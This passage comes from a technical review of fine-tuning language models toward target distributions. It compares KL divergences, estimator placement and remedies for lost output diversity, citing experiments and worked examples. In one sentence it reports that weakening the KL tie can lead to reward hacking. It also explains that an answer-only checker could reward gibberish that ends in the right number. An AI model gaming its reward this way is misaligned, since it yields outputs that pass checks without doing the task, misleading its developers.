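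When every text had to contain a particular word, training with forward KL left the policy further from the target than training with the other usable divergences did, even when forward KL was used to measure the distance. The likely cause is noise in the pseudo-reward. In every experiment, Jensen–Shannon gave a good compromise between meeting the demands and keeping variety. The divergences ranked the same in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

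To separate the effect of misspecification from that of the training path, Go and colleagues chose a target that a network with the policy's architecture could represent exactly. Under reverse KL, variety dropped sharply early in training, then recovered as the policy spread to the rest of the target. Forward KL still lagged behind. Reverse KL can therefore cause a temporary collapse even when the policy can match the target, and a developer who stops training before the recovery would keep the collapsed model.

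### From forward to reverse KL in a theorem prover

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, apply f-DPG to RLVR. Their target for each problem is the filtered model. To fit it they use α-divergences, a family with a dial α that runs from forward KL at 0 to reverse KL at 1. Up to a constant factor, the pseudo-reward in their method, α-DPG, is

min( (p(x)/πθ(x))^(1−α) − 1, 10 )

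The cap of 10 limits the influence of any one sample. The table applies this formula to four kinds of answer:

| Answer | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 times too rare | 10 (capped from 99) | 10 (capped from 30.6) | 9 | 0.005 |
| Correct, as common as in the target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, 10 times too common | −0.90 | −0.82 | −0.68 | −0.002 |
| Incorrect | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

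At low α, training strongly favours correct answers that the model produces too rarely and discourages those it produces too often. At α = 0.999, all correct answers receive nearly the same reward, so the method reduces to REINFORCE with a reward for correctness and no penalty. The range of α ends there because the exact reverse KL to the filtered model would be infinite.

The experiment used Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. The base model was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover already trained on examples of Lean code. The team took 10,000 solvable problems, held out 200 for testing and trained on the rest for about three passes. They sampled 256 proofs for each test problem and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

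Pass@1 and pass@256 measure different things. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others scores 50% on both. A model that solves each problem in 1% of its attempts scores 1% on pass@1 and about 92% on pass@256.

The main baseline was GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. GRPO did far better than the base model with one attempt per problem, but the base model overtook it at about 16 attempts. With α = 0.25, α-DPG had the best pass@256 of all the methods and still improved considerably on the base model's pass@1. With α = 0.999, its pass@1 matched that of the RL methods, and it generally did better than GRPO at larger k. At α = 0.75 and above, however, the base model caught up with or overtook the trained models given enough attempts.

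Kruszewski and colleagues also tracked individual problems. Training with GRPO or with α-DPG at α = 0.999 made many medium-difficulty problems easy, but the resulting models could no longer solve many of the hard ones within 256 attempts. With α-DPG at α = 0.25, only three problems became unsolvable. On one problem they examined closely, all 16 proofs sampled from the GRPO model were identical.

They attribute the loss of variety to reverse KL, but their default version of GRPO has β = 0, so its objective doesn't refer to the base model at all. A version with β = 0.1 kept nearly all the coverage, and it too made only three problems unsolvable. Leaving out the penalty therefore explains much of the difference between GRPO and α-DPG. The fitting divergence may explain the rest, since α = 0.25 still had a higher pass@256 than GRPO with the penalty, but the two methods also differ in other ways,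 including the cap.

The evidence comes from one task and one base model. The test set has 200 problems, so each problem is worth half a percentage point of pass@256. Training at α of 0.5 or below was unstable without the cap. The cap also weakens the link to the theory, because at α = 0.25 a correct proof that is 25 times too rare counts the same as one a million times too rare. Kruszewski and colleagues have not determined whether α changes the best policy the network can represent or only the path of training. They propose raising α gradually during training to find out.

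### Other attempts to preserve variety

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, present their method as a move from maximizing reward to matching a distribution. Their target is the base model multiplied by exp(15 · reward), which in this notation is KL-regularized RL with β = 1/15. They fit it by minimizing a squared error:

( log Z + log πθ(x) − 15 · r(x) − log π0(x) )²

FlowRL minimizes the squared difference between the log-probabilities that the policy and the target assign to a response. A small additional network learns log Z, the log of the target's normalizing constant. For samples from the current policy, the average gradient of this squared error is twice the gradient of the reverse KL to the target, so in theory FlowRL fits the same target with the same divergence as ordinary KL-regularized RL.

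In practice, FlowRL divides the two log probabilities by the length of the answer, but not the reward term, to keep training stable on long answers. If the error reached zero, a one-unit difference in reward between two 1,000-token answers would multiply the odds in favor of the higher-reward one by e^15,000 instead of e^15. The actual target is therefore far more concentrated than the stated one.

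FlowRL nevertheless did well in its own tests. On six maths benchmarks, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with FlowRL averaged 48.4% accuracy, against 38.3% for GRPO and 43.3% for PPO. With 7 billion parameters, the lead over GRPO was about 3 points. Another AI model rated FlowRL's solutions nearly twice as diverse as PPO's. Given the length adjustment, the stated target cannot explain these gains. Correcting for samples from an outdated policy mattered, since the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 35.6% to 26.7% without it.

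*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DMPO, which aims to approximate forward KL. For each prompt, DMPO samples a group of answers and assigns them target shares in proportion to exp(reward/temperature), without reference to the base model. It then computes the policy's shares from each answer's average log probability per token, and adds the squared difference between the two sets of shares to GRPO's loss.

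Here too, averaging over tokens changes the meaning of a match. Suppose two 400-token answers have rewards of 1 and 0, at a temperature of 1. Their target shares differ by a factor of e. For the policy's shares to match, the answers' average log probabilities per token must differ by 1. The better answer is then e^400 times as likely as the other, whereas sampling in proportion to exponentiated reward would make it only e times as likely. DMPO's policies did have lower entropy, a measure of randomness, than GRPO's.

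The test problems included planning short routes and colouring graphs, with scores based on how close each valid solution came to a good reference solution. DMPO scored 43.9% on text problems and 43.1% on problems with images, against 40.1% and 38.4% for GRPO. The matching term alone scored 38.5%, about the same as GRPO, so the gains required both terms. DMPO also gained 2 points on maths. In the same maths tests, FlowRL scored 40.2%, below GRPO's 42.5%.

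Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, change the penalty instead. Their method, DPH-RL, first finds the prompts that the base model already answers correctly in at least six or seven of eight attempts, depending on the model. On these prompts, it penalizes forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence from the base model, using correct answers that the base model wrote before training. This keeps the trained model close to the base model filtered for correct answers, and with forward KL it amounts to supervised training on those answers. On all other prompts, DPH-RL maximizes reward without a penalty, so it has no single target across prompts.

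They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write database queries, then tested it on similar queries and on maths:

| Model | Queries, single most likely answer | Queries, pass@8 | Queries, pass@16 | Maths, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 66.2 | 67.7 | 52.4 |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0 | 69.8 | 71.8 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 70.1 | 71.6 | 61.0 |
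| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 70.5 | 72.4 | 60.2 |

On the database queries, forward and reverse KL gave almost the same results, and every trained model in the table fell short of the base model at 16 attempts. The large difference was on maths, where DPH-RL preserved the base model's ability and the reverse-KL penalty did not. KL(πθ‖π0) is lowest when the policy equals the base model, so the reverse-KL penalty alone does not push the policy to narrow, although the paper argues that it does. DPH-RL also differs from this baseline in rehearsing stored correct answers and in applying its penalty only to mastered prompts. These differences, rather than the direction of the KL, may explain the maths results.

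### The gradient of the penalty

All these comparisons assume that a program which claims to penalize reverse KL actually does so. In practice, programs estimate the divergence from sampled tokens. For a token drawn from the policy, let ρ = π0/πθ be the ratio of the two models' probabilities for that token. Two estimators are common:

K1 = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

K1 and K3 both equal the KL divergence on average, because the average of ρ under the policy is 1. K3 is never negative and usually varies less than K1. A third estimator, K2, is half the square of log ρ.

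An accurate estimate of the divergence does not guarantee an accurate gradient. The estimate depends on the policy's own parameters, as DPG's weight does, so the full gradient again has two terms:

E[K · ∇log πθ] + E[∇K], with tokens drawn from πθ

A program computes only the first term if it subtracts the estimate from the reward, because it then treats the estimate as a fixed number, and only the second if it adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates.

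In the review example from the first section, the base model writes "good" or "bad" with equal probability, and the policy writes "good" 90% of the time. The policy has one parameter, the log odds of "good". A positive gradient means that the penalty pushes the policy back toward the base model:

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.198 | Reverse KL, as intended |
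| K1 in the loss | 0 | No penalty |
| K3 in the loss | 0.400 | Forward KL |
| K3 in the reward | −0.202 | Reverse KL minus forward KL |

K1 in the loss has no effect on average because its gradient is ∇log πθ, which averages to zero. K3 in the loss has the same average gradient as the forward KL, KL(π0‖πθ). K3 in the reward gives the reverse KL gradient minus the forward KL gradient, which in this example pushes the policy further from the base model.

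GRPO puts K3 in the loss, so its penalty acts like forward KL on each next-token distribution, even though it looks like reverse KL in the published objective. For one-token outputs, the optimum is then β · π0(x)/(c − r(x)), as derived at the start of this section, instead of the exponential formula. Longer outputs have no such simple formula, because the policy also determines which unfinished texts the penalty applies to.

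Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested all four combinations by training Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on maths problems. K1 in the loss made training unstable at some values of β, probably because it adds noise without useful signal. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried. The other two combinations were stable, and K1 in the reward gave the best results. Compared with K3 in the loss at β = 0.05, it gave Qwen average relative gains of 6% on maths and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%.

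These comparisons use the same β for both estimators, but that may not make the penalties equally strong. In the review example, the penalty from K3 in the loss is twice as strong as the penalty from K1 in the reward. Shah and colleagues also found that smaller β gave better scores with both estimators, so a weaker effective penalty could account for part of K1's advantage.

Another error arises when the training samples come from an earlier version of the policy, as they often do in large training runs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, point out that each sample's KL estimate needs an importance weight, πθ/πold, which GRPO omits. If the samples in the review example came from a policy that wrote "good" half the time, the unweighted K3 estimate would average 1.27, while the true divergence is 0.368. Multiplying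 by the weight corrects the average. Differentiating through the weight also supplies the gradient term that K3 in the loss leaves out, so the correction helps even when the samples come from the current policy.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with corrected gradients. Their best result on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, was 52%, compared with 47% for DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, and 41% for GRPO itself. The improvement cannot be attributed to the corrected gradient alone, because the team also changed how training clips large weights and periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy. At the end of training, forward KL scored higher on the 2024 problems and reverse KL on the 2025 ones, so neither direction was consistently better.

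## Why fine-tuned models lose diversity

Korbak, Perez and Buckley offered the Bayesian inference view partly to explain how the KL penalty prevents collapse. Yet fine-tuned models often lose diversity even with the penalty. Researchers have given three explanations: the target distribution is concentrated, the target is varied but the network cannot match it, or the target changes during training.

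### More success, fewer solvable problems

The best-known evidence comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared open models trained with RLVR on maths, code and visual problems with their base versions, giving each model many attempts per problem and measuring pass@k. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds. In one maths test of a 32-billion-parameter model, the base version solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts.

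Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school maths questions. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was valid throughout, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. Sampling from a trained model at a higher temperature, which makes its choices more random, did not close the gap with the base model, even when the two had the same entropy.

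The Lean provers of Kruszewski and colleagues, described in the previous section, showed the same crossing. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) instead found that three RL-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a clear lead over their base models. However, that test stopped at 16 attempts, and many of the crossings that Yue and colleagues found came after more attempts than that.

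### Coverage and variety

Falling pass@k looks like a loss of variety, but the two are different. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that always writes the same correct proof has a pass@k of 100%. On a single problem, pass@k can fall only if the probability that one sample is correct falls, so a drop in average pass@k means the model got worse at some problems. Suppose a base model solves problem A half the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 47.5%, but average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 50%.

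With a reward of 1 or 0, however, the target distribution raises the log odds of success by 1/β on every problem. At β = 0.1, samples from the target solve A almost every time and B 99.8% of the time. A policy that matched its target would therefore have a higher pass@k than the base model for every k. Yue and colleagues mostly studied training without a KL penalty, but any policy that maximized expected reward over all distributions would also solve both problems every time. Falling coverage on the training problems is therefore a sign that training has not reached its optimum.

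Another of their measurements supports this. They subtracted each trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. A filtered model would solve every problem the base model can solve on its first attempt, so its gap would be zero or negative. Across six RL algorithms, the gap on held-out problems was between 42.6 and 43.9 percentage points.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model bounds the trained model's reasoning. This bound is loose for the target. In the earlier example, the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is only 2.5%, but the target at β = 0.1 solves it more than two thirds of the time. Sampling rarely finds such solutions, so training seldom reinforces them. Their evidence that trained models reuse the base model's reasoning is also limited, because they compare how likely each model's solutions are under the base model on only two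 problems. They leave open whether RL at a larger scale would eventually surpass the base model.

### A target with little variety

If the base model gives every output some probability, so does the KL-regularized optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes in a corollary that the policy therefore cannot collapse, but that does not follow because a positive probability can be too small to matter.

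*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) calculates how strongly a small difference in reward can favor one output over another. Suppose two outputs are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a common setting for the KL penalty's coefficient, the better one is e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as likely under the target distribution. A policy that never produced the other output would match the target almost perfectly. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus has the same problem, because the ratio still grows exponentially with the difference in reward.

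A larger β does not reliably fix this. In one of their simulations, an output with a reward of 0.75 had a log probability of −4.05 under the base model, and an output with a reward of 1 had a log probability of −5.95. The target makes them equally likely only when the difference in reward divided by β equals the difference in log probability:

β = (1 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) = 0.132

At β = 0.15, the target favours the more familiar output by a factor of 1.3. At β = 0.1, it favours the better one by a factor of 1.8, and at β = 0.01 by a factor of about 10 billion. With three or more good outputs, each pair generally becomes equally likely at a different β, so no single β makes them all equally likely.

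GX-Chen and colleagues also attribute collapse to equally rewarded outputs keeping their relative probabilities from the base model. They count this as a cause because they call a target "multimodal" only if it gives all high-reward outputs high probability. By that standard, the base model may already have collapsed. With binary rewards, the target preserves whatever variety the base model had among correct answers, so it can explain why training fails to add variety but not why training removes it.

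In their simplest experiment, they asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with a model that gave only one answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model preferred, and the rest on 2. The target keeps the base model's odds, so 1 remains the more likely answer under it. Something in the training, rather than the target, must therefore have driven some runs to 2.

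### Changing the reward to change the target

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In each batch, MARA treats outputs whose reward reaches a threshold as good and picks the good output that is most likely under the base model as the anchor, z. It then gives every good output x the reward

r(z) + β · (log π0(z) − log π0(x))

Outputs below the threshold keep their original rewards. The correction exactly cancels the base model's preferences:

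π0(x) · exp(new reward/β) = π0(x) · exp(r(z)/β) · π0(z)/π0(x) = π0(z) · exp(r(z)/β)

MARA's target distribution gives every good output the same probability. In the earlier five-output example, the three correct outputs have base probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. At β = 0.1, MARA uses the output with probability 0.22 as the anchor and raises the rewards of the other two from 1 to 1.079 and 1.020, respectively. Each correct output then has a target probability of one third.

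MARA worked well on the task with 1 and 2, where many runs learned to give both answers almost equally often. On open-ended questions, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a reward model. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a similar algorithm on which they built MARA:

| Model | Reward in training | Reward from a different reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
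|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors for distinct kinds of answer are about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version has a notable lead. Every trained model was less diverse than the base model by the semantic measure. In a drug-discovery task, MARA found more unique high-scoring molecules on average than the standard method (6,834 against 6,569 in one setting), but it did no better on measures of how much the molecules' structures differed.

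MARA's exact target would be a poor one for long texts because it gives every good text the same probability, however strange the text is. If a checker tests only the final answer to a maths problem, nearly all the texts that pass are gibberish followed by the right number. In an ordinary target, such texts are rare because of the low probability the base model gives them, but MARA cancels this effect. MARA works in practice because training samples from a policy that starts out fluent, and training stops long before the policy reaches this optimum.

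### A target out of reach

Dymetman starts from a varied target, the filtered model, and asks what happens when no setting of the network's parameters can reproduce it. As β shrinks, even a small gain in accuracy outweighs any loss of variety. In the five-output example, one policy keeps the correct outputs in the base model's proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. Another is wrong 2% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. Below a β of about 0.064, the repetitive policy scores higher on the objective. The filtered model would score higher than both for any sufficiently small β, but a misspecified network cannot represent it, which can leave only policies that give up some accuracy or some variety.

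Dymetman argues that language models are often in this position. To write one fixed text, a network only has to make each token follow the previous ones, but to spread probability over all correct texts in the right proportions, it has to coordinate its choices wherever the texts diverge.

His experiment uses the three-token texts mentioned in the section on the optimum. With a vocabulary of three tokens there are 27 such texts, and the nine whose first and last tokens match earn a reward of 1. The base model is right about 35% of the time. The policy is a bigram model, which sees only the previous token. With so few texts, a program can compute every gradient exactly:

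| β | Entropy of the trained policy, in nats | Probability of 000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 97% |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 99.6% |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0. At β = 0.2, nearly all the probability is on 000, 111 and 222, and at smaller β, nearly all of it is on 000. The same pattern appeared with eight randomly generated base models, although the final entropy varied.

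Dymetman attributes the collapse to misspecification, which explains only part of it. In a bigram model, the middle token alone determines the last one, which has to equal the first. A policy that is always correct can therefore use each middle token with only one first token, so it can cover at most three of the nine correct texts. Misspecification thus explains the loss of six texts, but not the loss of two more. A bigram policy can come as close as we like to writing 000, 111 and 222 in the base model's proportions. That policy is always correct, and it has a lower KL divergence from the base model than a policy that always writes 000, so its objective is higher at every positive β. Gradient ascent must therefore have stopped short of the best bigram policy.

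A remark in the same paper supports the same conclusion. When Dymetman gave the policy access to both previous tokens, it could represent the target exactly, but it still collapsed when trained from the base model at small β. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse.

Ordinary gradient ascent has a bias that could produce this result. Suppose a policy has one adjustable score per output and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalizing them. Without a penalty, each step changes the score of output x in proportion to

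πθ(x) · (r(x) − average reward)

Suppose two correct outputs have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and an incorrect one has 0.2. If correct outputs earn a reward of 1 and incorrect ones earn 0, the average reward is 0.8, so the scores of the correct outputs rise by 0.12 and 0.04 times the step size. The gap between them widens although both earn the same reward. A KL penalty counteracts this, but its effect on an output's score is also proportional to the output's current probability, so an output with a probability near zero recovers very slowly. Li and colleagues, who introduced DMPO, similarly describe training that reinforces the first high-reward answer it finds, though they attribute this to reverse KL.

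Dymetman also computed the bigram policy with the lowest forward KL from the filtered model. This policy kept much more variety but was correct only 39% of the time, barely more often than the base model. A developer who wants correct answers would not choose it, so the experiment shows a severe trade-off between variety and correctness as well as a flaw in the standard objective.

### A target that moves

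Huang and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the moving target described earlier, because without a penalty, random errors in one update carry over into the next update's target.

A model that trains on its own samples as if all of them were correct has nothing to learn, and the average change in its parameters is zero, but it still loses diversity. Suppose it gives two answers with equal probability, and random variation in one batch shifts the split to 60–40 in either direction. Its entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats. The model then trains on samples from the new split, so nothing pulls it back to 50–50.

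Under their theorem, expected entropy falls if entropy is a concave function of the parameters along every possible update. With two answers and their log odds as the only parameter, entropy is concave only while the likelier answer has a probability below about 82%, so the theorem covers the beginning of a collapse better than its end. In their experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, entropy nevertheless fell over long runs, even when every sample received a reward of −1, which pushes down common answers more often than rare ones. In ordinary RL, subtracting a baseline to reduce noise slowed the fall.

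Sampling noise can explain why some runs in the experiment with 1 and 2 ended on the less likely answer, but not Dymetman's results, because he used exact gradients.

Huang and colleagues also warn against treating every fall in entropy as a loss of useful variety. For a model that is correct with probability ρ,

total entropy = entropy of right versus wrong + ρ · (entropy among correct answers) + (1 − ρ) · (entropy among wrong answers)

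Wrong answers are usually more varied than correct ones. Suppose wrong answers have an entropy of 60 nats and correct answers have 20. Raising accuracy from 30% to 80% would cut the total entropy from 48.6 to 28.5 nats without changing the mix of correct answers.

### Protecting correct answers and hard problems

This decomposition suggests a more selective penalty. Huang and colleagues' conditional KL (CKL) measures the divergence between the policy and the base model after conditioning both on success. Each correct answer in a group of samples is penalized in proportion to its log-ratio, log(πθ(x)/π0(x)), minus the average log-ratio of the group's correct answers. If three correct answers have log-ratios of 2, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 1, so the first is penalized in proportion to 1 and the others receive a bonus in proportion to 0.5. If the probabilities of all three have risen by the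 same factor, there is no penalty, so the policy can become more accurate without being penalized.

With binary rewards, the ideal optimum of this objective is the filtered model for every positive β, because only that model achieves both the maximum expected reward of 1 and the minimum penalty of 0. With the ordinary penalty, the optimum only approaches the filtered model as β goes to zero.

When Huang and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on maths problems with GRPO, a strong ordinary penalty limited accuracy, while CKL reached higher accuracy with a similar variety of correct answers. The model trained without a penalty did well on problems like those in the training set but collapsed on a much harder set, where the CKL model did better. The paper presents these comparisons as curves, with few exact figures.

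CKL offers little protection on hard problems, because it needs at least two correct answers in a group. With the groups of four used in these experiments, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time produces two or more correct answers in only 1.4% of groups.

Maximum-likelihood RL (MaxRL), which Tajwar and colleagues proposed in 2026, addresses hard problems more directly. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the full version maximizes the average over prompts of log ρ, where ρ is the success rate on a prompt, while plain RL maximizes the average of ρ. Since the gradient of log ρ is the gradient of ρ divided by ρ, MaxRL weights a problem with a 1% success rate 100 times as heavily as plain RL does, and a problem with a 50% success rate only twice as heavily.

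A version with a finite order K maximizes

−[(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ)²/2 + … + (1 − ρ)ᴷ/K]

Each (1 − ρ)ᵏ is the chance of failing k times in a row, or 1 minus pass@k. Apart from a constant, the objective is therefore pass@1 + pass@2/2 + … + pass@K/K. With K = 1 it is plain RL, and larger values of K also reward succeeding at least once in several attempts. For any single prompt, MaxRL pushes the policy in the same direction as plain RL. It can protect coverage of hard problems, but it gives the same score to a model that produces ten different correct proofs of a theorem and one that produces a single proof, if both succeed equally often.

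### Training without a penalty

Like many RLVR developers, Yue and colleagues followed two earlier projects in setting β to 0 for most of their own training runs, to avoid constraining what the model learns. When β is 0 and rewards are binary, all policies that are always correct are equally good under the objective, however repetitive their outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the expected-reward objective itself leads to collapse, so poor exploration and weak regularization don't fully explain it.

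Without the KL penalty, each update moves the policy toward a changing target, the current policy conditioned on success. An ideal update would preserve the odds between correct answers, so a sequence of ideal updates starting from the base model would still lead to the filtered model, which is the base model conditioned on success. The number and size of the updates would determine how close the policy gets, as 1/β does when there is a penalty. In real training, noise or a biased gradient can remove an answer, and nothing in the objective restores it, because the base model affects only the starting point.

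Restoring the KL penalty does not always preserve diversity. When Yue and colleagues added one with β = 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower. In the Lean experiment, by contrast, β = 0.1 preserved nearly all the base model's coverage. A penalty 100 times weaker may have been too weak to help, but that would not explain why it made pass@128 worse. However, *SAGE* (2026) reports that weakening the tie to the base model often destabilizes training and leads to reward hacking or a lower pass@1.

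### Telling the explanations apart

With graded rewards, all three explanations can be true at once. A small β can make the target narrow, the network may be unable to match even that target, and noise can narrow the policy further. With binary rewards, the explanations conflict. GX-Chen and colleagues call collapse "a natural consequence of correctly solving the RL problem", whereas the other two explanations, and the bias of the gradient, apply only if training misses the target.

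An extended version of the task with 1 and 2 could separate them. Suppose a model may answer with any of ten numbers, all equally correct but not equally likely under the base model. Running the base model on the ten answers gives the target's odds exactly, and they are the same for every β. The explanations then make different predictions:

| Cause of collapse | Across random seeds | With a more flexible network | With larger batches | Starting from a policy trained at a larger β |
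|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated target | Always the base model's odds | No change | No change | No change |
| Target out of reach | The same wrong odds each time | Less collapse | No change | No change |
| Sampling noise | Different answers win | Little change | Less collapse | Little change |
| Bias of the gradient | The base model's favourite wins | Little change | Little change | Less collapse |

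GX-Chen and colleagues' results are more consistent with sampling noise and gradient bias than with a concentrated target, since most runs ended on the base model's most likely output but some did not. However, a task with one prompt cannot explain why trained models stop solving hard problems. To investigate this, a researcher could train one copy of a model on easy and hard problems together and another on the hard problems alone. If only the first copy stopped solving the hard problems, updates for the easy ones would be the likely cause.

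## Sampling from the target without retraining

Explanations for lost diversity differ on whether the target or the training causes it. Sampling directly from the target, without training, would help decide between them. It would also let a developer see what kind of outputs a reward and a value of β favor before starting a training run.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley say the main advantage of the Bayesian view is that it separates modelling, which means choosing the target distribution, from inference, which means producing samples from it. Either step can fail on its own, because the target may not express what people want or the samples may not follow the target. Fine-tuning is an inference method that stores an approximation of the target in a network's parameters. The alternative is to leave the base model unchanged and do extra computation whenever it generates text.

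### Rejection sampling

The simplest method is to draw texts from the base model until one passes a check. The texts that pass are exact samples from the filtered model. If a text from the base model passes with probability A, the average number of draws is 1/A. Getting a GPT-2 text that contains "Paris" takes about 2,000 draws. Because the filtered model's KL divergence from the base model is log(1/A), each additional nat multiplies the average number of draws by about 2.7.

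With graded rewards, the program keeps a text with probability exp((r(x) − R)/β), where R is an upper bound on the reward. The average number of draws per kept text is exp(R/β)/Z. For rewards of 1 and 0, this is at most 1/A, but a reward model's scores may have no known maximum. If R is 1 higher than necessary and β is 0.1, sampling takes about 22,000 times as long. If R is too low, texts with rewards above R appear less often than they should, because their acceptance probability cannot exceed 1.

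Some checkers can detect a failure before the text is finished, such as a syntax error in a partial program. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) records each invalid opening it finds and removes that opening's probability from the distribution used for later draws. The samples still follow exactly the model's distribution restricted to valid texts, and the acceptance rate never falls.

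Blocking invalid tokens as the model writes is faster but distorts the distribution. Suppose a model is equally likely to open with either of two tokens, and 1% of continuations are valid after the first, while all are valid after the second. The filtered model opens with the first token about 1% of the time, but a program that only blocks invalid tokens would still open with it half the time.

### Training a proposal, then rejecting

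Rejection sampling repeats the full computation for every output, while training does most of it once. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) combine the two methods in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*. They first prove that training alone cannot always produce the filtered model. Their proof assumes that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. If a base model writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a program checks the solution, then the filtered model writes only puzzles that have solutions. The token probabilities of a language model that matched it exactly would therefore quickly reveal whether a puzzle had a solution. The theorem concerns exact matches in specially constructed cases and doesn't limit how good an approximation can be.

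Fine-tuning also cannot guarantee that every output passes a check, because the network still gives every token some probability. Kim and colleagues' method, GUARD, trains a proposal with DPG and then rejects any output that fails. For the proposal q and the distribution q′ of its accepted outputs,

KL(filtered‖q) = KL(filtered‖q′) + log(1/acceptance rate)

This is the Pythagorean identity again. DPG reduces the left side, which limits both the remaining distortion and the number of samples that rejection sampling needs. Some distortion usually remains because rejection doesn't change the relative probabilities that the proposal gives to the texts that pass.

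In one test, 30-token texts from Gemma-2B, a small Google model, had to contain "amazing". The base model needed 435 draws per success on average, and the trained proposal needed 2.4. In another, GPT-2 had to write very positive endings for stories with unhappy openings, and the number of draws per success fell from 200 to 3.3. Training for the first task used 800,000 samples. Since the trained proposal needs about 433 fewer draws per text, it would make up for those samples after roughly 1,850 texts, not counting the computation for gradient updates.

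Kim and colleagues also tried prompting the model to include "amazing". This raised the acceptance rate without training, but the accepted texts were less varied and tended to use the word near the beginning. Using the prompted model to supply DPG's first samples worked best, as it gave DPG enough texts containing the word to train on.

### Steering unfinished texts

Rejection sampling generates a whole text before rejecting it, even if the first few words made rejection likely. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) instead extends many texts in parallel and shifts computation toward the promising ones as they grow. Judging an unfinished text s requires the lookahead term W(s), the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's possible completions. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train a network to estimate this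 term and call the estimate a twist function, ψ(s).

The procedure repeats the following steps until the texts are complete:

1. Extend each of K unfinished texts by one token v, drawn from a proposal q.
2. Give each text the weight (π0(v | s)/q(v | s)) · ψ(s followed by v)/ψ(s).
3. Draw K texts from this set, with replacement, in proportion to their weights. Promising texts may appear several times, and others disappear.

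At the last token, the actual exp(r(x)/β) replaces the estimate in the numerator. Multiplying the weights over a whole text cancels the intermediate twists and leaves π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β)/q(x). The method therefore converges to the target as K grows even when the twists are poor, although poor twists waste samples.

In the five-output example, resampling with exact twists would reduce the share of texts that begin with token A from the base model's 35% to the target's 28%. The twists can also guide the proposal, which then samples each token in proportion to the base model's probability for it times the twist that would follow it. This proposal matches the target distribution if the twists are exact.

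Zhao and colleagues train the twists by raising them for openings of texts from the target and lowering them for openings that the current twists make likely. They tested the method on a 33-million-parameter story model, with a target that kept only stories a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws to find one such story. Nearly exact sampling needed far fewer parallel texts with the twist-guided proposal than with the base model as the proposal.

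### Measuring a trained model's distance from the target

SMC also provides a way to test whether RL training has reached its target. By the identity derived with the optimum,

KL(πθ‖π*) = log Z − (E[r(x)]/β − KL(πθ‖π0)), with x drawn from πθ

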